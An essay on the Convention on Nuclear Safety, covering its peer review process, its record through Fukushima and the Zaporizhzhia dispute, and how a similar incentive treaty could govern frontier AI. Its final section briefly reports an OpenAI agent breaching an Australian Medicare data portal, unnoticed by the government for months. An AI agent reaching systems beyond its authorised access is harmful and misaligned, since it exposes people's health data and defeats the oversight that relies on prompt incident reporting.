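# The Convention on Nuclear Safety as a model for an AI safety treaty

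## What an incentive convention is and how its peer review works

Some writers on AI governance want states to conclude a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They would model it on the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). Each state would accept general safety duties, report to the others on how it meets them, and answer their questions. The treaty would have no international inspectors and no penalties.

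The CNS covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Delegates from 84 countries adopted it in Vienna on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in the United Nations system, acts as its secretariat. According to the IAEA's overview *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, the convention had 98 contracting parties in December 2025: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Most of them have no reactors. The contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026) counts 37 members with nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, is not on the list of parties published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

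### Why states chose a treaty without inspectors

After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments first addressed how to respond to such accidents. Within five months they adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on mutual assistance, as Flakus and Johnson recount in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (1998). The IAEA had drafted guidelines on both subjects a few years earlier, when states would not accept binding rules on either. Neither convention covers how a state should site, build or run a reactor to prevent accidents.

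That took another eight years. Monica Washington, in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), attributes the delay to a long habit of treating reactor safety as a domestic matter. The IAEA had published safety standards for decades, but they were mandatory only for projects it assisted. It carried out safety inspections only by invitation, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its safety rules with "safety missions".

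Governments had several reasons for refusing binding technical standards. Reactors differed in design and age, and the operator of an older plant could sometimes make up for a design defect by changing procedures, so a uniform rule might have ruled out plants that were acceptably safe. Safety features such as containment buildings were also expensive, and some countries needed the power. Armenia, for example, reopened a Soviet-designed plant that had been idle since 1989 because it was short of energy. Countries with strong regulators had a different reason to resist, since critics feared that states would agree only on weak standards, which would undercut the stricter national rules already in force.

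The end of the Cold War made a limited agreement possible. Eastern and Western specialists had more contact with each other, and analys.se's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2006), a Swedish background paper, describes how a shared view of basic safety principles developed, with a 1988 report by an IAEA advisory group as a milestone. Western governments also worried about the older Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the papers sent to the Senate with the treaty, presented the treaty as a way to press Eastern European governments to support their new and still fragile regulators.

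Legal and technical experts negotiated the text in seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994. According to *International convention on nuclear safety* (1994), by IAEA staff members Jankowitsch and Flakus, the experts agreed in May 1992 to base the treaty's duties on the IAEA's draft safety fundamentals, and in October that the treaty should have an "incentive character". Countries with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted mandatory safety controls run by the IAEA, while regulators, nuclear technicians and states with large programmes preferred incentives. Washington reports that the deciding argument was that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would do more for safety than any outside control.

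### Binding duties without enforcement

An incentive convention is a treaty with binding but general duties that relies on shared interest and peer review, instead of sanctions, to get states to carry them out. The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) uses the phrase "this incentive Convention" without defining it. The definition here combines the preamble's next paragraph, which commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" and not to "detailed safety standards", with the IAEA's description of the review method as "non-coercive". The U.S. Department of State told the Senate that the bar was set low so that countries could join early, while their safety institutions were still immature, and improve under review.

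The main duties stand in Articles 6 to 19.

| Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 6 | Review existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements urgently, and plan to close plants that cannot meet the need |
| 7 | Maintain national safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement |
| 8 | Give a regulator adequate powers, staff and money, and separate its functions effectively from the promotion and use of nuclear energy |
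| 9 | Ensure that the licence holder bears prime responsibility for safety |
| 10–13 | See to it that operators give safety due priority, have enough money and trained staff, allow for human error and assure quality |
| 14 | Ensure systematic safety assessments before construction, before start-up and throughout a plant's life, with testing and inspection |
| 15 | Keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and within national limits |
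| 16 | Maintain and test emergency plans, and inform the population and neighbouring states |
| 17 | Assess each site and its effects, and consult neighbours who might suffer from an accident |
| 18 | Require several layers of protection in plant design ("defence in depth") and proven technology |
| 19 | Ensure operation within defined safety limits, incident reports to the regulator and use of lessons from experience |

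These articles contain hardly any numbers. Most of them oblige a party to take "the appropriate steps" towards a goal, and each state sets its own dose limits. Even when Article 6 requires a government to close a plant that cannot be made safe, the government can weigh energy needs and economic effects in choosing the date. According to Washington, the drafters softened that language after some states argued that they could not afford to shut reactors without compensation. Parties also do not have to adopt the IAEA's standards, but their peers can ask them to show that their own rules protect the public at least as well.

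Under the convention, inspection and punishment happen within each state. Article 7 requires the national regulator to inspect plants and to be able to suspend or revoke a licence. Article 14 uses "verification" to mean checks that a plant still matches its design and the national rules. There is no outside check on the state itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) therefore records that the convention has no verification provisions, in the arms-control sense of independent checking that a party's statements are true.

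The CNS is legally binding, but it has no means of compelling parties to uphold its standards (Hibbs, 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). A party that has no independent regulator or submits no national report breaks international law but faces no penalty. Thirteen parties submitted no report for the latest review meeting, in April 2026, and eleven others, including China, submitted theirs late. In response, the Contracting Parties listed all of them by name in the *Summary Report* and encouraged fuller participation. None of the thirteen operates a nuclear power plant, which limits how much safety information was missing, but the reporting duty in Article 5 applies to every party.

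### One review cycle

Article 21 sets a maximum of three years between review meetings. The parties kept to this limit from the first meeting in 1999 until 2017, then cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the COVID-19 pandemic and held a joint eighth and ninth meeting in 2023. The most recent full cycle ended with the tenth meeting, held from 13 to 24 April 2026.

A cycle starts about nineteen months before the meeting, when the parties gather to elect officers and divide themselves into country groups. In 1999 they decided to assign whole countries to each group, rather than subjects such as siting or emergency planning, so that the same reviewers would see all of a country's safety system. Under the current rules, set out in the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese edition of the review guidelines, parties are sorted by the size of their nuclear programmes and then assigned to groups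 by lot. If three of the seven largest programmes are drawn into the same group, the draw starts again. No officer may serve in the group that reviews his or her own country. There were seven groups for 2026.

**The national report** is due seven and a half months before the meeting. It explains how a government meets each duty and what it has done about the problems reviewers raised last time. The regulator usually leads the work. France's nuclear safety authority coordinated the French report and submitted it on 28 August 2025, four days before the deadline, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The US regulator, the NRC, worked with an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, on *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The guidelines encourage operators to contribute, so the report is a self-assessment by the people who run and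 regulate the plants. It is also a lot of work, and before the first meeting American officials estimated that preparing would cost their country up to $1.1 million. States with no nuclear programme may report only on emergency preparedness.

**Written questions and answers** come next. Any party may question any other, including parties in other groups, through a restricted database. Questions are due four months before the meeting and answers one month before. In the 2026 cycle the parties asked 5,481 questions. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Thirty-three parties asked none, and the other 65 averaged about 84 each. Meanwhile, a coordinator in each group sorts the questions by treaty article and looks for patterns, and a rapporteur drafts a review report on each country.

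**The country group session** opens with a short presentation by the country under review, usually led by its regulator. Its delegates then answer the written questions, and a discussion follows. Members of the group take full part, but delegates from other groups may only watch unless their country submitted substantive written questions on the report under review. Finally, the members agree on the country review report.

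That report records findings under four headings, which the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) define. A Challenge is a difficult or demanding issue for the country, or a weakness it needs to fix. A Suggestion is an action that would improve how the country carries out its treaty duties. A Good Practice is a new or revised measure that has worked in at least one country, contributes significantly to safety and is not yet widely used. An Area of Good Performance is an accomplishment worth commending, even if other countries have managed it too. In 2026 the groups recorded 164 Challenges, 57 Suggestions, 22 Good Practices and 207 Areas of Good Performance, although the parties noticed that groups had judged by different methods.

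All four kinds of finding need the consensus of the group, which includes the country under review. Often that country has identified the Challenge itself. This arrangement helps keep the exchange frank and the government willing to act on the result. It also gives a government considerable scope to keep criticism it rejects out of the formal findings.

**The final plenary** takes place in the second week. Rapporteurs present each group's findings, each country may reply, and the parties adopt a summary report by consensus. They also identify problems that many countries share. In 2026 these included the loss of experienced staff, extreme weather, unreliable supply chains and the use of AI in work related to nuclear safety.

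**Follow-up** happens in the next cycle, which ends with a meeting from 9 to 20 April 2029. Each government's next report should explain what it did about its Challenges and Suggestions, and the reviewers consider whether it could have done more. Most of the pressure on governments comes from this follow-up and from the number of countries raising a point. Hibbs notes that when many parties voice the same concern about a state's report, it is a sign that the state's safety regime may need to change. If the government does not act, they will probably raise the concern again at the next review, three years later.

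### Confidentiality and disagreements

Article 27 keeps the debates on national reports confidential and preserves states' right to protect commercial secrets and security information. The country review reports stay in the restricted database. The IAEA publishes each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the government objects. Journalists may attend the opening session and the adoption of the summary report. The summary report identifies countries that filed late, but it doesn't name the countries with safety concerns, such as a weak regulator.

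Outsiders therefore depend largely on what each government chooses to tell them about its own review. A typical example is *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, in which the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, reported that other countries had praised its inspections and emergency preparedness, and that all participants agreed Lithuania was meeting its obligations. This may well be true, but readers have no country review report to check it against.

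Article 29 requires parties that disagree over the treaty's meaning or application to consult one another at a meeting of the parties. If the talks fail, they have no court or arbitrator to go to. A majority of the parties can call an extraordinary meeting between the regular ones. In 2026 Ukraine told the other parties that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in armed conflict. The plant was under Russian occupation. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed the Russian presence for preventing effective regulation by Ukraine and rejected Russia's claims about the plant. Other parties disagreed over the reporting on it. The meeting's president attached the competing statements to a separate report, and the convention offered no procedure for deciding between them.

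### Inspections, protocols and pledges

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement with each state, inspectors visit facilities, compare the records with the material present, and use the agency's own instruments and surveillance equipment. CNS reviewers work from a state's written account and its answers to questions, and do not enter plants. The IAEA does send safety experts to power stations through a separate service, but only when a government asks for them. The two systems also address different problems, since a government has every reason to hide diverted plutonium but at least some reason of its own to want a dangerous reactor fixed.

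In a framework convention, another design, states first agree on general aims and add precise obligations later in protocols. For example, they followed the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits particular chemicals. The CNS has no annexes and makes no provision for protocols, so the parties have to amend it under Article 32 to tighten its duties. If they cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting must send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, and two thirds of all parties must then adopt it. The amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties ratify it, and it binds only those that have ratified. An attempt to add stricter design requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident failed in 2015. The parties have found it much easier to change the review procedure, which they can do by consensus, and the guidelines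 are now in their ninth revision.

Governments commit to less under a voluntary pledge than under the CNS. The IAEA's codes of conduct on research reactors and radioactive sources, for example, offer guidance without legal force. The CNS binds the states that ratify it, and a state that gives written notice to leave remains bound for a year. Binding and voluntary commitments can work together. The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which the parties adopted in place of the failed amendment, is not legally binding, but the IAEA guidelines now recommend that every country review report include a factual statement about it.

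## Whether peer pressure has changed nuclear safety practice

The convention has attracted the wide membership that its drafters wanted. Japan, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, China and Russia had all ratified it by July 1996, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine followed in 1998 and the United States in April 1999. India signed on the first day, in September 1994, but did not ratify until March 2005. In 1999, 46 parties owed a report for the first review meeting. By 2008 the number was 60, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The number is now 98.

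Iran is the only country that operates a nuclear power plant outside the convention. TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011) reports that a senior IAEA official publicly urged it to join in June 2011, shortly before the Bushehr plant was due to start generating power. Russia had more leverage because it was helping to build the plant, and its foreign ministry told GAO that further help might depend on Iran's joining. Bushehr now runs, and an IAEA fact sheet updated in February 2026 still lists Iran as a non-party, so either Russia never set the condition or Iran ignored it. In a letter quoted in Al-Monitor's *Iran accuses UN nuclear watchdog of inaction, warns of risk from attacks* (2026), Iran's atomic energy chief said the plant had been targeted four times by April 2026. Because Iran has not joined, its neighbours have never had a CNS report on the plant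 to question.

### How fully the parties take part

| | 2023 meeting | 2026 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 81 | 87 |
| Submitted no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 9 | 11 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Parties that asked no questions | 30 | 33 |

About 89% of the parties attended each time. Questions per party fell from more than 65 in 2008 to about 56 in both 2023 and 2026, because the number of questions grew more slowly than the membership. A few countries ask many of the questions. France's regulators sent questions to more than 80 countries in the 2026 cycle and received over 240, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Ukraine asked 276 questions while at war.

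The Contracting Parties say that weak participation limits the review, and the presidents of the two previous meetings had noticed the same problem. Shortages of money and staff explain part of it. Half of the countries that answered GAO's survey said a lack of resources had limited their attendance, and more than three quarters could not send people to all the country groups, which meet at the same time. The eleven parties absent in 2026, like those that filed no report, have no nuclear power plants, so poor answers from countries that do take part may matter more than these gaps. In their 2023 summary report, the parties complained that some replies that arrived on time had no technical substance.

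### What governments say they changed

It is much harder to show that any of this made reactors safer. GAO made the most systematic attempt. It surveyed 64 parties, 32 of which replied, and interviewed representatives of 17. Together, the survey and interviews covered 40 parties. The countries that replied ran 404 of the world's 437 power reactors, and nearly all of them called the convention very or somewhat useful for safety at home and worldwide.

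Chinese and Pakistani representatives told GAO that the convention had been influential in making their countries' regulators more independent and effective. The treaty was meant to produce this kind of change, but GAO does not name the laws or reorganisations involved. The American example is more specific but much smaller. After other governments questioned the US report for the 2008 meeting, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant licensees. Russia and Finland began developing a better system of communication between their plant operators after their officials met at review meetings.

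Some of the influence seems to come before foreign governments ask any questions. American officials told GAO that regulators and operators think harder about even routine procedures when they know their peers will read about them. Most of the countries surveyed also said that writing the report gave them a better opportunity to examine their own programmes. This is plausible, and it would work even if reviewers were reluctant to criticise.

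Still, the causal evidence is weak. Most of the people who praised the convention were officials who take part in it, and nobody can observe how China's regulator would have developed had China stayed out. Peer pressure was also not the only influence on safety. The United States and 20 other countries and organisations contributed $1.9 billion to make Soviet-designed reactors safer, and the European Union spent a similar amount on nuclear safety abroad. The EU also made closing the oldest Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia a condition of membership, which explains those closures better than questioning at the convention's review meetings does.

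The convention's influence on EU law is easier to trace. In 2009 the EU adopted a nuclear safety directive based partly on the convention's obligations, and member states had until June 2011 to write it into national law. The directive allows the European Commission to enforce in court duties that had depended on peer review.

### Fukushima

Other governments had reviewed Japan in four cycles before an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. In its last national report before the accident, submitted in 2010, Japan said it had implemented the convention. Hibbs concludes that, in retrospect, Japan had failed to meet the convention's standards on licensing, rulemaking and oversight, especially the duties to keep its regulator independent and to site plants safely.

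The first of these failures was easy to see, because Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The parties knew that this kind of arrangement was a problem. The public summary of their 2008 meeting mentioned continuing concerns about the independence of some countries' regulators but did not name the countries. Japan was also one of eight countries that posted their 2005 national reports on the IAEA's public website but not their 2008 reports, and it had not posted its answers to other governments' questions there since 2002.

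Since the country reviews are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone pressed Japan about its regulator or its tsunami defences. If reviewers raised these points, Japan did not act on them in time; otherwise, reviewers missed two of the main weaknesses in four rounds of review. Japan's 2010 report came too late to help, because the meeting to discuss it was due in April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident. The accident led Japan to create a separate nuclear regulator in September 2012, which more than a decade of peer review had not done.

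In response to Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, and the IAEA put forward similar ideas. China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. At an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, the parties left the treaty text unchanged but revised the guidelines for reports and reviews and set up a working group on effectiveness and transparency.

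Governments have become more open about their reports. Only 26 of 60 parties posted their 2008 reports on the IAEA's public site, but in 2020 the IAEA posted every report submitted for the eighth review.

### The failed amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing to amend Article 18, on design, to require new and existing reactors to meet specific safety targets. Few governments objected in principle to the demands on new reactors, but the effect on existing ones was divisive.

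European governments overwhelmingly supported the amendment. They had for years required owners to keep upgrading their plants, and Hibbs explains that the cost had been bearable because electricity companies were mostly regulated monopolies. In the United States, where plants competed in a market, regulators had relied more on cheaper measures and ordered fewer major design changes. The United States and other countries with older reactors argued that upgrading them to the latest standard would be ruinously expensive, and sometimes impossible, so many would have to close. Opponents also warned that some nuclear states would refuse to take part in a treaty with compulsory technical requirements.

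Commercial rivalry may also have contributed. Westinghouse's AP1000 is designed to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while France's EPR and Russia's VVER-1000 catch it outside. Manufacturers lobbied their governments to prevent any new rule that would classify their own design as unsafe or give a competitor an advantage.

The parties debated the proposed amendment for eight days in April 2014 without agreement and sent it to a diplomatic conference. By the time that conference met in February 2015, opponents had nearly ensured that a non-binding statement would replace the amendment. The resulting Vienna Declaration says that new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid long-term contamination outside the site if one occurs. It also says that owners of existing plants should assess them regularly and make reasonably practicable improvements in good time. France's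 regulator considered this outcome a setback because it did not strengthen any state's legal obligations.

The declaration has at least become part of the review. In 2023 all but one of the countries with operating reactors confirmed in their national reports that they had reflected its principles, and the other explained its position in its presentation. In 2026 reviewers commended France for trying to bring its older reactors as close as possible to the safety level of new ones. But European regulators were already demanding upgrades before 2015, so France's case is poor evidence that the declaration changed anything. Stronger evidence would be a country that had opposed the amendment later making expensive changes to old plants because its peers kept asking.

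### Zaporizhzhia

In 2023 Ukraine told the other parties to the convention that war prevented it from fully meeting its obligations. The summary report recorded this and referred to "the situation in Ukraine", but did not discuss the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant or who had occupied it. Afterwards 41 parties signed a statement condemning Russia's actions (UK government, *Ukraine*, 2023). They also complained that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions (European External Action Service, *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting*, 2023).

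By 2026 Russia was claiming in its national report that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. The UK replied in its statement that under Article 4 only Ukraine could report on the plant, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Two weeks before the meeting, European regulators had undertaken in the *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) to work with their governments on a common position. Euratom and 26 EU states then condemned the Russian claim, and eleven other countries supported them. They listed ten articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out, including those on inspection, an independent regulator and qualified staff.

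The IAEA's director general and the president of the meeting asked delegates to keep to technical matters. After discussions that ASNR calls lively, the parties agreed on a summary that recorded the loss of control over the plant without naming either country. Euratom and its allies still welcomed the summary. At the same meeting, Russia and two other countries gave presentations on strengthening national regulators.

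Peer pressure did not change Russia's conduct at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and it would be unreasonable to expect a safety review to end an occupation. But because the review's summary required consensus, any wording about the occupation needed Russia's agreement. Information about conditions at the plant comes from IAEA experts stationed there, who work outside the CNS process.

### Reviews that send people to the plant

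The IAEA has been sending teams to power stations since the early 1980s. Washington describes how these operational safety missions worked in the 1990s. The IAEA recruited ten to twelve experts for each mission, usually with at least ten years' experience in or with nuclear plants. Over one to three weeks, they read plant documents, watched people work, interviewed them and discussed their observations with the managers. Sometimes they advised that keeping a reactor running without improvements would be unwise, but the government still made the decision.

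A team like this can notice things that a national report leaves out. It cannot make a country follow its advice, and critics suggested that many governments wanted approval more than recommendations. One proposal was that the IAEA refuse a mission unless the country agreed to a return visit. The CNS parties now encourage one another to invite missions regularly, with follow-up visits to check what has been done, and national reports are supposed to explain how the country responded to the findings. Governments thus use the convention's review of national reports to press each other to accept a more demanding review on site. But on-site review has also failed to catch or correct serious problems. An IAEA team examined Japan's regulatory system in 2007, and the regulator remained inside the economy ministry until after the Fukushima accident.

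Nuclear companies review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded after Chernobyl. Reviewers from other operators visit the plant. WANO also publishes numerical indicators in 11 areas, including industrial accidents and unplanned automatic shutdowns. Operators have a strong reason to care about a badly run plant on another continent, because an accident there can turn the public against all of them. However, the detailed review reports are confidential, so WANO does little to help the public judge a particular plant.

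The EU goes furthest in requiring states to take part in peer review. Since a 2014 revision of its nuclear safety directive, member states have had to assess a shared technical topic at least every six years, let the others review the results, and follow up on the findings. They began with the ageing of reactors in 2017 and later turned to fire protection. Because all member states assess the same topic, a weak assessment is easier to spot than in a CNS report, which covers a country's whole safety system. The CNS also holds topical sessions, but these are presentations and discussions open to all parties, with no national assessments to compare.

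### Optimists and doubters

Writing in 1997, before the first review meeting, Washington was hopeful that governments would want their peers' approval, become used to explaining themselves, and gradually accept more demanding obligations. GAO's report on the convention that year was more cautious, pointing out that the parties had not settled how detailed their national reports would be or how countries would review them critically. The parties have since settled the procedure, but they have not accepted more demanding obligations. The 2015 conference is the clearest evidence against that part of Washington's prediction.

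Washington also expected some of the difficulties. Reviewers might sympathise too much with a colleague's problems, go easy on others in the hope of similar treatment, or play down dangers to protect nuclear power's reputation. The proposed safeguards included visits to countries before the meetings, small groups whose members would get to know each other over time, and a willingness to name countries that fell short. The parties have adopted little of this. The lottery gives countries new reviewers each cycle, and the group that a French official chaired in 2026 had 14 countries. Being named for a late report is also much less embarrassing than being named for an unsafe reactor.

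Hibbs, writing after the amendment failed, thinks the convention may well have raised countries' ambitions and contributed to higher standards, but that its success "can't really be quantified". This is partly because the parties have chosen not to measure it. Half of those GAO surveyed said the lack of performance measures limited the convention's usefulness, and GAO recommended that the United States encourage other countries to include such measures in their reports. In 2026 the parties still counted questions and findings but did not measure changes in safety. They did order a survey of how effective their review process is, focusing on its latest procedural changes.

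## What the same design would look like for AI and who recommends it

States and security specialists applied the CNS design to other dangers long before anyone suggested it for AI. In 1997 governments reused it in the Joint Convention, a sister treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. A few years later some biosecurity specialists wanted a similar treaty to prevent unauthorised access to dangerous pathogens. The fullest general argument is Tammy de Wright's *The "Incentive" Concept as Developed in the Nuclear Safety Conventions* (2007).

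### When the model can work elsewhere

De Wright starts from game theory. A government that neglects reactor safety saves money and still benefits from its neighbours' caution, while other countries bear part of the damage if an accident follows. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because states do best as a group if all comply with the treaty, but each does better by cheating. They can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again, because a state that cheats may damage its reputation, lead others to stop complying, or provoke retaliation. The CNS relies mainly on reputation. De Wright thinks reputation has only a marginal effect, so it is most likely to change a government's behaviour when cheating would bring little gain.

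De Wright gives several reasons why nuclear safety suits such a treaty:

- Much of the harm from an accident falls on the country that caused it.
- Governments want a secure power supply, so they would protect their reactors even without a treaty.
- National reports and review meetings make it harder to hide a lapse.
- Many parties have no reactors, and so no reason to overlook another country's failings in return for the same favour.
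- Operators also face industry reviews, IAEA missions and liability for damage.

Reputation alone is less effective when more of the harm falls abroad. The Joint Convention is somewhat stricter than the CNS. It specifies in detail what national reports must cover, and it lets parties turn to mediation or arbitration if they cannot settle a dispute by talking. De Wright suggests it is stricter because waste can cross borders and no country depends on waste for electricity. De Wright expects the incentive model to fail for carbon emissions, because nearly all the damage from one country's conduct falls on others. Outside narrow fields like nuclear safety, De Wright recommends the model mainly where wide membership is the priority and a stronger treaty would deter states from joining.

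These conditions have held up better than De Wright's praise for the CNS. De Wright called early doubts about peer review unfounded and rated the chance of detecting a violation as high. The article cited the 2005 review meeting, which concluded that every party attending was in compliance, although Japan's regulator was still inside the economy ministry. De Wright did recognise that governments may try to manipulate what others know about them, and that stronger temptations to cheat would call for better information, for example from compulsory inspections.

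### Who recommends it for AI

Support for the CNS as a model for AI governance consists of short recommendations. The clearest is in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by an expert group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report calls for the UN General Assembly to mandate a global platform for AI safety and lists the CNS's peer review as one of four examples the platform could learn from. The others are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scientific assessments, the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules and the emergency procedures in the International Health Regulations. A footnote credits the CNS with promoting continuous improvement through peer reviews, but the report offers no evidence of the convention's results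 and does not explain how an AI version would work.

They also do not want a pure incentive convention. Their platform would have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and states would gradually take on compliance obligations through international conventions. No international body has such authority under the CNS. The appendix to the World Internet Conference report matches 25 proposed mechanisms with international precedents, none of which is the CNS. One mechanism, a continuing assessment of how well countries comply, with violations affecting their international reputation, comes very close to peer pressure. For this, the report cites the World Trade Organization's reviews of trade policy and the IAEA's supervision of compliance.

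Most other writers who look to nuclear history choose precedents other than the CNS. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and cites ten that discuss the IAEA as a model for an AI institution. Others use the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American-Soviet arms control, or the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The title of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is typical. Hatz does not discuss the CNS, but the search may have missed some works on it because it covered only publications in English, and its example terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear safety".

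A better explanation is probably that the CNS, as an international agreement about reactor safety, falls between two literatures. According to Hatz, researchers who study reactor safety mostly want lessons for regulation within a country, and look at agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Those who want international agreements usually look to weapons control. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) comes closer than most by drawing on the IAEA's nuclear safety regulation.

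*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a general survey, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, including scientific panels, bodies that set norms, and bodies that enforce restrictions. None of the seven is a treaty under which governments review each other's safety systems, although such a treaty would combine norm-setting with the coordination of national policy.

Some related proposals would be compatible with peer review. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a broad framework convention with specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues also favour one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that scientists from China and the West have called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. CNS review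 meetings already bring nuclear regulators together in this way.

### The treaty, duty by duty

Nobody appears to have published a draft of a CNS-style AI treaty, so the version below is an illustration. It keeps the order of the CNS articles and replaces reactors with frontier AI systems.

| CNS article | What a party to the AI treaty would have to do |
|---|---|
| 6, existing plants | Review models already in use, and withdraw any that developers cannot make acceptably safe |
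| 7, national law | Pass safety rules, and give a regulator power to inspect developers and stop a training run or release |
| 8, regulator | Fund and staff that regulator, and keep it separate from agencies that promote AI |
| 9, licence holder | Make the frontier developer primarily responsible for safety |
| 10–13, management | See that developers put safety first, have enough qualified staff, and check their own work |
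| 14, assessment | Require a safety assessment before training, before use inside the company, before release, and after major changes |
| 15, radiation | No close equivalent |
| 16, emergencies | Test plans for stopping a dangerous system, and warn other states that it may affect |
| 17, siting | Little equivalent, because a model can do harm far from the data centre that runs it |
| 18, design | Require several independent safeguards, so that one failure does not cause an accident |
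| 19, operation | Set limits on what a system may do, and require developers to report incidents and learn from them |

Article 18 also requires technology proven by experience or testing. Frontier AI developers could not meet that standard the way reactor builders do, because each new model can do things earlier ones could not. An AI treaty would have to rely on testing and on tighter limits at first.

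The duty to have a separate **regulator** would be easy to apply to AI, but it could embarrass many governments, which often want to build up a national AI industry, buy its products and regulate it at the same time. Several of the works that Hatz reviews favour a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. Reviewers could ask how many of the regulator's staff can test a frontier model, who pays them, and whether they have ever delayed a release. A government institute that tests models only when companies agree would not satisfy Article 7, however good its tests were.

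Governments could still use private auditors. In one proposal in Hatz's review, these auditors would check companies' governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies would carry out the most safety-critical model tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how auditors could examine a developer's risk assessments, emergency procedures and safety culture, a concept from the nuclear industry. Under a CNS-style treaty, however, other states would not be entitled to see these audits and would have to rely on each government's description of them.

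An AI treaty would have to settle which state must answer for a developer, a question that rarely arises with reactors. The CNS makes the country where a nuclear plant stands responsible for it. An AI company may have its headquarters in one state, train a model on computers in another, and sell it worldwide. A workable rule would be for the headquarters state to report on the decisions to train and release the model, and for the state with the data centre to report on physical security. Models that anyone can download are harder to cover, because many organisations may then run and modify them. The developer could still answer for the decision to release the model, but no single company would control its later use.

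For **safety assessment**, the nuclear field has a stricter principle than the CNS text. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues call it "affirmative safety" in a work that Hatz reviews. Under this principle, developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Before training, they could only forecast those risks, since the model doesn't exist yet. The assessment would therefore have to cover the planned scale of training, the security of the computers, the tests to run during training, and the results that would make the company stop. Like the radiation limits under the CNS, the thresholds could differ from country to country, and reviewers could ask a government with loose limits why its neighbours had chosen tighter ones.

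**Incident response** needs more than Articles 16 and 19. National reports every three years are too slow for an emergency. An AI treaty would need a notification clause or a companion agreement, like the early notification convention for nuclear accidents. Governments would also have to decide in advance which events require notification. Ortega, another author in Hatz's review, recommends that developers do the same. The World Internet Conference report suggests learning from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which ranks nuclear events by severity. A similar scale for AI would help governments distinguish a harmless test failure from an agent entering another state's systems.

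Finally, the parties would have to agree on the treaty's **scope**. Nuclear power plants are easy to identify. For AI, states could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, but as methods improve, developers could build dangerous models below it. The treaty could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities in tests, although someone would have to decide which models to test. A list of frontier developers would be simpler to administer, but it would have to change often, and governments would argue over whose companies belonged on it.

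Military systems would be more contentious still. The CNS leaves out military reactors, although NTI notes that India declared when it signed that the treaty should cover them. The Joint Convention has a useful compromise. As De Wright describes, it covers military waste once a state has permanently moved it into a civilian programme, or if the state chooses to declare it. An AI treaty could similarly exclude purely military models but cover any that later entered civilian use. It would still cover a general-purpose model that serves both armies and ordinary customers, at least in its civilian use, though governments would probably withhold a good deal about it.

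### An illustration: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

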